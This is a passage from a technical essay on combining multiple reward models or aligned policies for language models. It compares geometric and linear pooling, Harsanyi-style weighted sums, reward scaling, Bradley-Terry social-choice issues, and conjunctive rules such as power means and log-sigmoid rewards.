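w₁ KL(P ‖ P₁) + … + wₙ KL(P ‖ Pₙ) = KL(P ‖ P\*) − log Z

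The last term does not depend on P, and KL(P ‖ P\*) is zero only when P equals P\*. In the running example the total is 0.97 for the geometric pool and 1.20 for the linear pool.

The KL penalty also measures divergence in this direction. If developers trained a new policy with no reward, only a KL penalty for moving away from each of the aligned policies, the optimum would be the geometric pool of those policies, weighted in proportion to the penalties. Anyone who accepts the KL penalty as the right measure of distance from one model therefore has some reason to accept the geometric pool as the right compromise between several.

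The other derivation uses scoring rules, which reward a forecaster according to the forecast and the outcome. The logarithmic rule pays log P(y) if y occurs. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, imagine a forecaster who hires several experts, pays each one wᵢ times that expert's own score, and receives the score of the combined forecast. If y occurs, the forecaster's profit is

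log P(y) − w₁ log P₁(y) − … − wₙ log Pₙ(y)

The geometric pool's profit is −log Z whichever outcome occurs. Any other forecast gives some outcome a lower probability than the geometric pool does, so its profit is lower if that outcome occurs. The geometric pool therefore has the highest worst-case profit. In the running example, its profit is 0.97 for all three responses, while the linear pool's is 1.50 for A or C and 0 for B.

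Neyman and Roughgarden match a pool to each scoring rule in this way, under a technical condition that most common rules meet. The quadratic score, which measures squared error, corresponds to the linear pool. The choice between the pools then depends on which errors matter. Probabilities of 0.01 and 0.001 are very different under the logarithmic score but almost the same under the quadratic score. When millions of users might ask a question, a tenfold difference in how often the response is dangerous matters a great deal, which favours the logarithmic score.

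This result is compatible with Pettigrew's argument that every member expects some linear average to be more accurate than a pool outside the range of such averages. Both are correct, even under the logarithmic score. In the running example, by each model's own probabilities, the expected score of the linear pool is 0.50 below that of the model's own forecast, and the geometric pool's is 0.73 below, so the linear pool is the better bet. The geometric pool scores better than the linear pool if B occurs, to which each model gives a probability of only 0.20, so it suits a group that wants a guarantee whatever the outcome.

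### Averaging log-odds

The geometric pool is also an average of log-odds. In Neyman's example, one weather forecaster gives sun, cloud and rain probabilities of 60%, 36% and 4%, and another gives 75%, 5% and 20%. As odds, these are 15:9:1 and 15:1:4. Taking the geometric mean of each pair of numbers gives 15:3:2, so the geometric pool is 75%, 15% and 10%.

Log-odds are a natural unit because evidence adds up in them. Under Bayes' rule, the new log-odds for a yes-or-no question equal the prior log-odds plus the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the answer is yes divided by its probability if the answer is no. If several experts share a prior, averaging their log-odds gives the opinion of an imaginary expert with the same prior and evidence of average strength.

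The geometric pool gives a lot of influence to confident forecasts. Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, compare a forecast of 0.1% with one of 50%. The linear pool gives about 25%, and the geometric pool about 3%. If both experts are well calibrated, 3% is more sensible, because an expert needs strong evidence to reach 0.1%, while a forecast of 50% favours neither answer. But an overconfident expert would have the same influence without the evidence to justify it.

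### What a Bayesian would conclude from the reports

A Bayesian who heard the experts' reports would want to use all the evidence behind them. Baccelli and Stewart (2020), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, ask when a pooling rule gives the same answer as that Bayesian. In their model, the experts start from a common prior, each learns for certain that the truth lies in some set of outcomes, and each reports a complete updated distribution. Everyone also knows which sets each expert might have learned contain the truth. The Bayesian can then work out what every expert learned, and should condition the prior on all of it.

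They prove that the geometric pool always gives this answer, and that any rule that always gives it must agree with the geometric pool throughout this setting. If someone has ruled an outcome out, one factor in the product is zero, so the pool also gives that outcome probability zero. On the remaining outcomes, every report is proportional to the prior, so the geometric average of the reports is too, provided the weights sum to one.

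Suppose four outcomes are equally likely. One person learns that the true outcome is one of the first three, and another learns that it is the first or the fourth. Only the first outcome fits both reports, and the geometric pool gives it a probability of 1. The linear pool gives it 0.42 and spreads the rest over outcomes that one of the two people has ruled out. Linear pools with positive weights give the Bayesian answer only when all members have learned the same thing.

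Language models rarely give a response zero probability, but filters do. Suppose one policy is the reference model restricted to responses that pass a safety filter, and another is the same model restricted to responses that pass a correctness test. Their geometric pool is the reference model restricted to responses that pass both, while their linear pool still produces some responses that fail one of them.

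The theorem doesn't determine the weights, because in this setting they make no difference. Baccelli and Stewart point out that the weights can even be negative, as long as none is zero and they sum to one. (A negative weight requires leaving out the outcomes that someone has excluded, because zero can't be raised to a negative power.) The theorem also doesn't cover evidence that makes an outcome less likely without excluding it. In the monster example, if the two searches are independent and the beds were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives Bed 3 a probability of 99.8%. The geometric pool's 94.6% is too low because it averages the two pieces of evidence instead of adding them.

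### When to add the evidence

Neyman uses a coin to show when each is right. The coin's bias is unknown, with every value equally likely, and two experts forecast tomorrow's toss. If they both watched the same toss today and it landed heads, each gives heads a probability of 2/3, and so should the group. If they watched different tosses and both landed heads, each still gives 2/3, but the group should give 3/4. The experts' reports are the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only the reports can be right in both.

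Dietrich and List therefore replace external Bayesianity when the members have private information. Their axiom of individualwise Bayesianity requires the same result whether one member learns something before pooling or the whole group learns it afterwards. They prove that only multiplicative rules satisfy this:

P(y) ∝ P₀(y) × P₁(y) × … × Pₙ(y)

where P₀ is a fixed distribution. The exponents show why the two axioms call for different weights. Evidence that only model i has enters a weighted product as L^wᵢ, so each weight must be 1 for the evidence to count fully. Evidence that all the models share enters as L raised to the sum of the weights, so the sum must be 1 for the evidence to count only once. With two or more models, both cannot hold. Dietrich proves that no pooling rule of any kind satisfies both requirements. The conflict disappears if all evidence rules outcomes out completely,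 because zero raised to any positive power is still zero.

Philosophers have discussed a closely related rule for one person who hears another's opinion. Kenny Easwaran and colleagues named it "upco", for "updating on the credences of others", and Pettigrew and Jonathan Weisberg have defended it. For a yes-or-no question, someone with credence p who hears a credence of q moves to

pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

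If one person's credence p is 0.8 and another's credence q is 0.5, upco gives 0.8, while the equally weighted geometric pool gives 0.67. Upco's result makes sense if the second person started at 0.5 and has learned nothing, because their lack of evidence is no reason to doubt the first person's evidence.

Multiplication can also overshoot, as in the coin example with separate tosses, where upco gives 0.80 instead of the correct 0.75. Today's tosses are independent once the coin's bias is known, but exact multiplication requires them to be independent once tomorrow's result is known. Genest and Schervish (1985), in *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating*, derive a product formula from Bayes' theorem under the same condition, that is, independence both given that the event happens and given that it does not.

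Most real cases fall between identical and independent evidence. Neyman derives the exact weights for a yes-or-no question when the prior is even and the experts' signals follow a normal distribution whose mean depends on the answer. For m equally informative signals with the same correlation ρ between every pair, the formula reduces to a weight for each expert of

1 / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With no correlation, every weight is 1, which gives the plain product. With perfect correlation, every weight is 1/m, which gives the geometric pool. Neyman reports that Satopää and colleagues got good results on real forecasts with weights that sum to 2, regardless of panel size. For a large panel, a sum of 2 corresponds to a correlation of just under one half.

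The same reasoning applies to reward models that estimate a single quality. If developers train five correctness models on the same human comparisons, the models probably share most of their errors, so averaging their rewards is close to right. Adding their rewards works better if the five models check a program in unrelated ways.

### Counting the reference model once

Every expert's opinion already includes the shared prior p, so multiplying n opinions counts the prior n times. Dietrich and List choose P₀ to correct for this. If nobody has private information, every expert still holds p, and the group should hold it too. The product of P₀ and n copies of p must then be proportional to p, so P₀ must be proportional to 1/pⁿ⁻¹.

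For aligned policies, the prior is the reference model π₀. The optimum for the sum of two rewards, as shown earlier, is the product of the two policies divided by π₀. For n rewards, with the penalty still at β, the same correction gives

π\* ∝ π₁ × … × πₙ / π₀ⁿ⁻¹

The error from omitting this correction grows with the number of models. Suppose the reference model gives three responses probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and developers align four policies to four rewards, each of which is the same for every response. All four policies equal the reference model, so the combined policy should too, but their plain product, after rescaling, gives the middle response a probability of 0.98 instead of 0.6. Raising a distribution to the fourth power and rescaling it is the same as sampling at a quarter of the temperature, so the plain product makes common responses more common for reasons unrelated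 to any reward.

Dietrich and List admit that their correction requires a lot of information, and panels of human experts seldom know what prior they share. Developers can apply the correction more easily because they usually still have the reference model. If the policies started from different reference models, developers can use Dietrich and List's more general formula, which divides each policy by its own reference model, multiplies the results together, and then multiplies once by the geometric pool of the reference models.

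The geometric pool needs no such correction, so developers can use it on policies whose reference model they cannot access.

### The division of outcomes

Opponents object that the geometric pool depends on how one divides the outcomes. For example, splitting an answer into paraphrases can lower its total probability. The pool therefore violates the marginalisation axiom, but Lindley replied that this axiom is not desirable because a group that obeys it ignores relevant information.

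The monster example illustrates his point. Both searchers give Bed 3 a probability of 49.98%. Because they looked under different beds, the right answer for the group is 99.8%. If both had looked under Bed 1, each would still have given Bed 3 49.98%, and that would have been close to the right answer. Only their probabilities for Beds 1 and 2 differ between the two cases. A rule that satisfies marginalisation sets the probability of Bed 3 without using those probabilities, so it cannot be right in both cases.

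The geometric pool also has an independence property of its own. The odds it gives to A against B depend only on the odds that the models give to A against B:

P(A)/P(B) = (P₁(A)/P₁(B))^w₁ × … × (Pₙ(A)/Pₙ(B))^wₙ

*Aggregating opinions through logarithmic pooling* (1984) derives the pool from a single axiom about such ratios, "Relative Propensity Consistency". The property is useful because nobody can list every possible response to a prompt. Developers can pool the models' probabilities for five candidate answers and get the same odds between them as if they had pooled over all possible text. With the linear pool, rescaling each model's probabilities to sum to one over the five candidates before averaging can change those odds.

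Lindley's reply works less well for paraphrases. The searchers' disagreement about Beds 1 and 2 comes from what they saw, so it is evidence about Bed 3. When one model prefers long sentences and another prefers short ones, their disagreement over two phrasings may not be evidence about whether the answer is better than a refusal, but the geometric pool still lowers the answer's probability because of it. This is reasonable if the scores reflect real differences in quality, since each phrasing then has a fault that one of the models has detected. The objection is more serious if the scores reflect quirks of the training data, because the pool then penalises good answers for having more than one wording.

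## The case for adding rewards

Adding rewards often produces the same system as pooling policies geometrically, but the argument for it doesn't require treating a policy as an expert with an opinion. A reward measures how good a response is, not how likely something is to be true. Very different scores from a helpfulness model and a safety model can both be correct, because an answer can be both useful and dangerous. Developers then have to decide how much helpfulness makes up for a given loss of safety, and a weighted sum makes that rate constant. With weights of 1 for helpfulness and 4 for safety, losing one point of safety always cancels a gain of four points of helpfulness, however safe the response was to begin with.

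Trading one reward off against another at a constant rate seems like a strong assumption. The main argument for it is a theorem published by the economist John Harsanyi in 1955, which derives the weighted sum from premises that do not involve addition.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem concerns a group whose members rank lotteries over outcomes. The members can be people or objectives such as helpfulness and safety. Pitis (2023) states the theorem with two premises in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*.

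The expected-utility premise is that each member's preferences, and the group's, satisfy the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The axioms require a consistent ranking, independence and continuity. Independence means that anyone who prefers lottery p to lottery q also prefers a coin toss between p and any third lottery r to a coin toss between q and r. Continuity rules out treating an outcome as so bad that no gain could justify even the smallest chance of it. Preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when they rank lotteries by the expected value of some utility function.

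The other premise, Pareto indifference, is that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. The group's utility V must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant:

V(p) = c + w₁V₁(p) + … + wₙVₙ(p)

We can see why by treating each lottery p as a point whose coordinates are the members' expected utilities, V₁(p) to Vₙ(p). If two lotteries have the same point, every member is indifferent between them, so the group is too. The group's expected utility V therefore depends only on the point. If a fair coin decides between two lotteries, the resulting point lies halfway between their points, and V lies halfway between their values. The same reasoning works for a biased coin. A function that preserves all such mixtures is linear apart from a constant, so V is a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities plus a constant.

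Any other rule has to give up one of the premises. Suppose response X scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, Y scores 0 and 1, and Z scores 0.5 on both. Developers who want balance decide to maximise the lower of the two scores. If they apply this rule to expected scores, a coin toss between X and Y gets 0.5, while X and Y get 0 each. They then prefer the toss to either of its possible results, which violates independence. If they apply the rule to each response separately, the toss gets 0 and Z gets 0.5. This violates Pareto indifference, because the toss and Z have the same expected score on each objective.

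Many people would accept the second violation, since a user who receives X gets a dangerous answer regardless of the average over other users. Pareto indifference excludes this reason because it considers only each objective's expected utility. A defender of addition can reply that if a dangerous answer is that bad, its safety utility should already be very low.

The weights can be zero or negative. Pitis chose the weak form of the Pareto condition so that a group can oppose a sociopath's preferences when everyone else is indifferent. Ensuring that all the weights are positive requires a stronger condition, that the group prefer whatever some members prefer and no member opposes.

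Harsanyi's theorem therefore leads to the same formula as the geometric pool, but for a different reason. His premises are about risk and don't require any model to provide evidence, so objections to treating policies as sources of evidence don't affect his argument.

Reward models may not measure the utilities that Harsanyi's theorem requires. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses the theorem to justify adding users' utilities when training on human feedback, but notes that its utilities concern definite outcomes rather than lotteries. If three responses had von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities of 0, 1 and 3, people would be indifferent between the middle response and a gamble with a one-third chance of the best and a two-thirds chance of the worst. If the same numbers are Bradley-Terry scores, they mean only that labellers, who were not asked about gambles, choose the middle response over the worst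 73% of the time and the best over the middle 88% of the time. Stretching the top of one person's utility scale leaves their ranking of definite outcomes unchanged but can change which response has the highest total across people, so the theorem supports adding reward-model scores only if the gaps between scores also reflect attitudes to risk.

Pitis also points out that the theorem assumes everyone uses the same probabilities, and that it fails when members' beliefs differ.

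### Setting the units

The theorem shows that weights exist but does not identify them, as Peitler and Schlag (2024) emphasise in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*. A utility function still represents the same preferences after being multiplied by a positive number or having a constant added. Adding a constant does not change how a weighted sum compares the options, but multiplying can. In the running example, doubling the helpfulness scores before averaging changes the probabilities of A, B and C from 0.235, 0.53 and 0.235 to 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05. "Equal weights" therefore has no meaning until the developers have chosen a unit for each reward.

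Bradley-Terry scores have a common unit, since a gap of 1 means that 73% of choices favour the higher-scoring answer. But adding the raw scores gives more influence to the qualities that labellers judge most consistently. If 98% of choices favour the better-spelled of two answers and 73% favour the safer of two medical answers, the spelling difference counts about four times as much as the safety difference.

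An alternative is to rescale each reward so that its worst outcome scores 0 and its best scores 1. Peitler and Schlag derive this rule from axioms. They strengthen the Pareto condition in Harsanyi's premises and add anonymity, which means that swapping the members' preferences doesn't change the group's ranking. They then consider two restrictions from Arrow's theorem, that the ranking not depend on preferences about unavailable options and that it not depend on which options are available. No rule satisfies all of these conditions, but slightly relaxing either restriction leaves exactly one rule, which adds the rescaled utilities. Relaxing the first means rescaling over everything that could conceivably happen, while relaxing the second means rescaling over only the available options.

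The two ranges can lead to opposite decisions. Peitler and Schlag use an example from Pearce with five children. Four of them get 1001 toys under option x and 1000 under option y, while the fifth dies under x and recovers from an illness under y. If the range contains only x and y, each child's preferred option scores 1 and the other scores 0, so x has the higher total, 4 to 1. If the range also includes the death of each of the other four children, an extra toy adds almost nothing to a child's score, and y has the higher total.

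Developers face the same problem when they rescale rewards among the responses to a single prompt. If the prompt asks for a cake recipe, every response may have a safety score between 0.990 and 0.995, and rescaling turns this trivial difference into a full point. Using the range over all prompts avoids this, but then a single extreme score can shrink all the other differences. Both methods assume that the distance from worst to best matters equally for every objective. Anonymity makes this assumption reasonable for citizens, but it is harder to defend for objectives, since the worst safety failure may matter far more than the least helpful response.

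Dividing each reward by its standard deviation assumes that a typical difference between responses matters equally for every objective. Suppose a safety critic gives 1 to safe responses and 0 to unsafe ones. If 1% of responses are unsafe, the standard deviation is about 0.10, so an unsafe response scores about 10 units lower than a safe one after scaling. If 10% are unsafe, the standard deviation is 0.30 and the gap falls to 3.3. Each unsafe response is therefore penalized less when unsafe responses are more common. If a sample contains none, the standard deviation is zero and the scaled reward is undefined.

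A reference response can also help put rewards on a common scale, but subtracting its score only sets the zero point, which doesn't affect how a weighted sum ranks responses to the same prompt. Setting the unit requires a second reference point, such as an answer that experts consider barely acceptable. The difference between the two scores then counts as one unit for each objective, which assumes that these differences are equally important.

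Each method of setting the weights involves a judgement about value, so developers may prefer to make that judgement directly. With two objectives, one judgement is enough to set the ratio of the weights. If developers are just willing to give up one point of safety for four points of helpfulness, safety should have four times the weight of helpfulness. They can test whether this rate is constant by making a second judgement about a much more dangerous response.

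### Goals that no single reward can express

Reinforcement learning usually uses Markovian rewards, which depend only on the current state and action. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask when a single Markovian reward can replace a rule for combining several rewards and still rank all policies in the same order. They prove that, for rules that depend only on each reward's expected total, this is possible only when the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum.

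They apply the theorem to four rules that people might want:

- Lexicographic priority ranks policies by the most important reward and uses the next one only to break ties. No single reward can express it if at least two of the rewards matter and are neither equivalent nor exact opposites.
- Maximin ranks policies by their lowest expected total. It fails unless one reward is always the lowest.
- Threshold counting ranks policies by how many rewards reach a set level. It fails if the choice of policy affects whether any of the thresholds is met.
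- Constrained maximisation first brings one reward up to a threshold and then maximises another. It fails unless the two rewards are equivalent or the threshold never separates one policy from another.

The difficulty with maximin is that it can prefer a policy that no weighted sum would rank above all others. For example, if one action earns a point of helpfulness and another earns a point of safety, maximin favours a policy that takes each action half the time. A weighted sum favours whichever action earns the reward with the larger weight, and if the weights are equal, it is indifferent between all mixtures of the two actions.

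Skalse and Abate compare their theorem to Harsanyi's but had to prove it separately. Harsanyi's theorem assumes a finite set of outcomes and considers every lottery over them, whereas an agent can follow infinitely many paths and its policies can produce only some of the possible lotteries.

How damaging this is depends on what developers need from a reward. If they only need one particular policy to be optimal, a Markovian reward is enough, provided the policy is deterministic and does not change over time. Skalse and Abate reply that training in complex environments rarely finds the optimal policy, so a reward also has to rank imperfect policies correctly.

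The theorem also allows thresholds on individual responses. Developers can subtract 100 points whenever a safety score falls below some level, and the result is still an ordinary Markovian reward, although it is no longer a weighted sum of the original scores. However, such a reward cannot express a threshold on the policy's average safety.

### Objectives with different time horizons

Agents that act over many steps usually discount future rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward one step later is worth 90% as much as the same reward now. Pitis shows that adding rewards causes problems when the objectives have different discount factors.

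In Pitis's example, an agent chooses each day between work and play. A day of play earns 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5, while a day of work earns 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the discounted rewards gives these totals:

| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work every day | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work every day | 3.18 |

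The agent therefore plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. But the next day it faces the same choice with the same values, so it plays again. It ends up playing every day, which is the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proves that the problem is general. Suppose the combined preferences satisfy Harsanyi's premises and dynamic consistency, meaning that what the agent prefers today for tomorrow matches what it will prefer tomorrow. If every objective has some influence, the combined discount factor must equal each objective's discount factor. So under these conditions, no Markovian combination can handle objectives that discount the future differently.

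Letting the weights depend on history fixes this. After each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor. After one day of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on is worth 2.70, while playing for one more day first is worth 2.68, so the agent keeps to its plan. It only has to store one extra number per objective.

This lets the first day's preferences determine all later choices. After ten days the weight on play is about 0.001 and the weight on work about 0.35. Pitis considers this a poor way to treat later decision-makers and proposes "historical discounting", which mixes some of the current starting weights back in at every step so that old preferences fade. If all the objectives have the same discount factor, the ordinary weighted sum is enough.

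### Fitting one reward to many people

Harsanyi's theorem takes each member's utility as given, but developers often fit one reward to many people's pooled comparisons, which is not the same as adding those people's utilities. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that if the reward can give every response any score, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by Borda count, which is a response's chance of winning against a randomly drawn alternative.

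Pooled comparisons generally cannot reveal the sum of people's utilities. Suppose one person prefers response X to Y by 3.2 points, and two people prefer Y to X by 1 point each. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, their probabilities of choosing X are 96%, 27% and 27%, which average 50%. Three indifferent people would also average 50%, but in this group X's total utility is 1.2 points higher than Y's. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons from each person instead of one can be enough to recover how preferences vary across the population.

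A single fitted reward can also fail in a more surprising way, by reversing a preference that everyone shares. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proved that this can happen even when the reward fits the data as well as possible. In the paper's model, each response has a list of numerical features, and both people's rewards and the fitted reward are weighted sums of those features. Adding people's rewards with positive weights avoids this failure, because if everyone's reward is higher for one response than for another, the sum is higher for it too.

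A small version of their construction has four responses that differ in length and accuracy:

| Response | Length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 1 |
| Q | 1 | 1 |
| R | 0 | 0 |
| S | −0.01 | 0.01 |

Two of three labellers like long, accurate answers and give accuracy twice the weight of length. The third only wants short answers. Answer S is slightly shorter and slightly more accurate than answer R, so all three prefer S. The labellers compare every pair of answers, and the best Bradley-Terry fit to their choices gives 0.33 points per unit of length and 0.21 per unit of accuracy. The fitted reward therefore ranks R above S.

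In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain that the labellers disagree about every pair except R and S, which stops the fit from making the score gaps large. This in effect limits the size of the feature weights. Within that limit, pairs that differ a lot have the most influence on the weights. R and S barely differ, so ranking them wrongly adds almost nothing to the loss.

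Ge and colleagues' theorem shows that fitting a linear reward with the Bradley-Terry loss, or any of a broad class of other convex losses, can reverse a unanimous preference. The same is true of every linear rule that uses only which response the majority prefers in each pair. They propose a rule that builds a ranking from the top down. Each position goes to the response that wins the most majority votes against other responses, chosen from those that a linear reward could put there without reversing any unanimous preference. The rule assumes that each person's ranking comes from a linear reward.

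More flexible rewards are not enough by themselves to repair the ordinary fit. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show that the reversal can still occur with polynomials of any fixed degree, and with neural networks that have one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitably bounded parameters. They conjecture that it extends to deeper networks and transformers.

Better data can prevent the best linear fit from reversing a unanimous preference. Each comparison can be represented by the difference between the two responses' features, which has a direction and a length. If the directions are spread evenly and all the lengths are equal, the reversal never happens, provided that at least two people have different preferences. Evenly spread directions are not enough if the lengths vary. Developers can equalise the lengths by rescaling the differences, but spreading the directions evenly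 may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones.

Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, take the data as they are. They add a separate correction to each response's score and look for the smallest total correction that restores every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as their method can keep. Such corrections always exist, but they do not carry over to new responses. The researchers therefore also penalise the linear part of the reward for the pairs it ranks incorrectly, and then use only that part.

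They tested this on data from the Habermas Machine, in which groups of five people ranked four AI-written statements on a topic. An ordinary linear Bradley-Terry reward reversed 2.24% of unanimous preferences and 22.71% of other majority preferences. Their method reduced these figures to 0.44% and 1.72%. All four figures come from the comparisons used for fitting, so they do not show how well the rewards rank new statements. They do suggest that an ordinary reward reverses some unanimous preferences, though fairly rarely, and often reverses other majority preferences.

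Nasipuri and colleagues also show that a linear reward with n features can produce any ranking of up to n + 1 responses if the features are in general position, meaning they have no accidental alignments. Real systems, however, have far more responses than features.

Adding features does not always improve a fitted reward. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) divides the reward's error into two parts. One comes from treating different responses as identical, and it shrinks as the features become richer. The other comes from cycles in people's preferences. If two thirds of people prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z and two thirds prefer Z to X, no scores can match all three majorities, and richer features expose more such cycles. A reward can always ignore extra features, so the best possible fit should not get worse as features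 are added. In the paper's experiments, however, the total error was often lowest with an intermediate number of features.

Conflicts between principles have a simpler remedy than conflicts between people. Hollender and Kraiczy treat each principle, such as helpfulness or low toxicity, as a voter. A single reward fitted to all the principles' comparisons can give a higher score to a response that is both less helpful and more toxic than another. Developers can prevent this by fitting a separate reward to each principle and adding the scores with positive weights, as long as each reward ranks the two responses correctly on its own principle.

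## The case for rules that limit trade-offs

In a weighted sum, high scores on some qualities can make up for a failure on another. People who favour a conjunctive rule think some failures should not be offset this way. A clear and friendly explanation is no use to a patient if the dose in it is lethal, and tidy comments don't fix a program that fails its tests. On this view, a response has to be safe and correct before its other qualities count.

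Defenders of addition reply that a lethal answer should already have a very low safety score. A Bradley-Terry score may not be that low, because it measures how consistently labellers prefer one answer to another, rather than how strongly. If a careless answer and a lethal one both lose to a safe answer 99% of the time, both score about 4.6 points below it.

A weighted sum can also miss good compromises. Gao, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *C-MORAL*, train language models to redesign drug molecules, where improving one property often damages another. Suppose one molecule scores 1.0 for potency and 0.1 for safety, a second scores the reverse, and a third scores 0.5 on both. No choice of weights puts the third molecule first, because its scores lie below the straight line between the other two. The geometric mean does put it first, giving it 0.50 and the other two 0.32 each.

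### From the average to the minimum

Power means arrange many of these rules by strictness. For n positive scores, the power mean with parameter p is

M = ((r₁^p + … + rₙ^p)/n)^(1/p)

In *Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits*, Sarkar, Pandey and Chowdhury (2026) use this family of means to set how much weight an algorithm should give to the people it serves worst. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the minimum. For any p below 1, moving a little from a higher score to a lower one raises the mean, and the smaller p is, the more the lowest score affects the result.

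With three responses, each rule can have a different favourite:

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1.00 | 0.20 | **0.60** | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| E | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.58 | **0.53** | 0.35 |
| F | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | **0.50** |

The rules differ in how large a gain in one score is needed to offset a loss in another. Under the arithmetic mean, a given loss always needs the same gain. Gao and colleagues show that a small gain in one score raises the geometric mean by an amount inversely proportional to that score. For response D, a small gain in safety therefore raises the geometric mean five times as much as the same gain in helpfulness, while for F the two gains raise it equally. The minimum depends only on the lowest score, so more helpfulness does not raise it for D or E.

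The minimum has a smooth version, −(1/k) log(exp(−kr₁) + … + exp(−krₙ)), which is the soft maximum from the linear pool turned upside down. The number k sets its strictness. For response D, safety gets 69% of the total weight when k is 1 and over 99.9% when k is 10. (Developers also take the minimum over several models that score the same quality, but as a guard against errors in the models.)

### Scores that can be multiplied

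A geometric mean needs positive scores, but Bradley-Terry rewards can be negative. Adding a constant to make them positive changes the result, as an earlier example showed, because the geometric mean of scores far from zero is close to their arithmetic mean. If the developers add 10 to every score in the table, the geometric means of D, E and F become 10.59, 10.57 and 10.50, which is the same order that the arithmetic mean gives. A geometric mean therefore limits trade-offs only when scores are close to zero.

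Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the minimum's ranking, but shifting one model's scores relative to another's can. Adding 0.3 to the safety scores alone changes the choice from F to E. The smooth minimum accepts negative scores but has the same weakness. All these rules therefore need a way to match helpfulness scores with equally good safety scores.

Gao and colleagues score each property with a logistic function centred on the chemist's target value, so a molecule that exactly meets a target scores 0.5 on it, whatever the property's units. They make the curve steeper for properties where a smaller change matters. For a property that is already good enough and should stay where it is, they multiply two such curves, which gives a high score inside the permitted range and a rapidly falling score outside it.

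*OneTrans-GSR* (2026), from ByteDance, describes a system that arranges products and videos on a shopping page. It combines scores for clicks, orders, sales and repeat purchases using a weighted geometric mean. Among the pages sampled for one request, the worst on each objective gets 0 and the best gets 1. A single zero would make the combined score zero, so the developers raise any score below 0.0001 to that value. With four equal weights, a score at that floor still cuts the result to a tenth of what a perfect score would give. The drawback of scoring pages relative to each other is that the worst page on an objective takes this full cut even if it is only slightly worse than the best.

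### Good on every count

Probabilities have a true zero, so it is natural to multiply them. Wang and colleagues turn rewards into probabilities and derive their rule in three steps.

They begin with the aim of alignment. Suppose each response either is good (G = 1) or is not. The developers want responses like those of the reference model, but only the good ones. By Bayes' rule, that distribution is proportional to π₀(y | x) P(G = 1 | x, y). Raising the last factor to the power 1/β lets the developers control how hard they select. The optimal policy for a reward u is proportional to π₀(y | x) exp(u(x, y)/β), and the two expressions match when

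u(x, y) = log P(G = 1 | x, y)

So the reward to train on is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good.

The next step is to define "good" as better than the reference response, which lets the Bradley-Terry formula supply the probability:

u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x))

where r_ref(x) is the reference response's score, so the free constant cancels.

With several properties, each has its own reward and its own reference. If the judgements on a given response are independent, as Wang and colleagues assume, the log probability of being good on every count is a sum:

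u(x, y) = log σ(r₁ − r₁_ref) + … + log σ(rₙ − rₙ_ref)

In their example, people prefer one response to the reference 90% of the time on each of two properties. They prefer a second response to the reference 45% of the time on one property and 99% on the other. Raw rewards are log-odds, so adding them multiplies the odds, which gives 9 × 9 = 81 for the first response and 0.82 × 99, or about 81, for the second. Training on the raw sum therefore favours neither. The chance of being good on both properties is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the first response and 0.45 × 0.99, or about 0.45, for the second. With β = 1, training on the transformed sum therefore favours the first by about 1.8 to 1.

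The two rules differ in how they treat success. Moving from a 99% to a 99.9% chance of success multiplies the odds by ten, so the raw reward makes the better response ten times as likely as the other, although few people could tell the two apart. The transformed reward makes it only 1.01 times as likely. Well below the reference, log σ(z) is close to z, so failures lower the total about as much as they would under the raw sum. Above the reference, log σ(z) flattens out and never exceeds zero.

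This limits how far success on one criterion can make up for failure on another. If a response matches the reference on helpfulness, making it perfectly helpful can at most double its chance of being good on every criterion, which offsets no more than a halving of its chance of being safe. The raw sum has no such limit. This rule is still milder than taking the minimum, because it allows some compensation. It is also still a sum, so a follower of Harsanyi could accept it as ordinary addition with better-chosen utilities.

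If developers used the product of the probabilities as the reward, without taking its logarithm, responses would rank the same, but rewards could only run from 0 to 1. With β = 1, training would then raise the odds of a perfect response over one certain to fail by a factor of at most 2.7, compared with the reference model. When the reward is the logarithm, training gives a probability of zero to any response that is certain to fail on even one count.

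The reference responses set the balance between properties, as weights would in a weighted sum. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues use variations on "I can't answer that" as references. A canned refusal is not a useful standard for helpfulness, so for that property they sample 64 responses to each prompt and use a high percentile of the scores. A lower reference makes a property easier to satisfy, and once it is satisfied, training concentrates on the others. If a reference is so high that no response comes near it, the curve is almost straight and the rule is almost the same as adding raw rewards.

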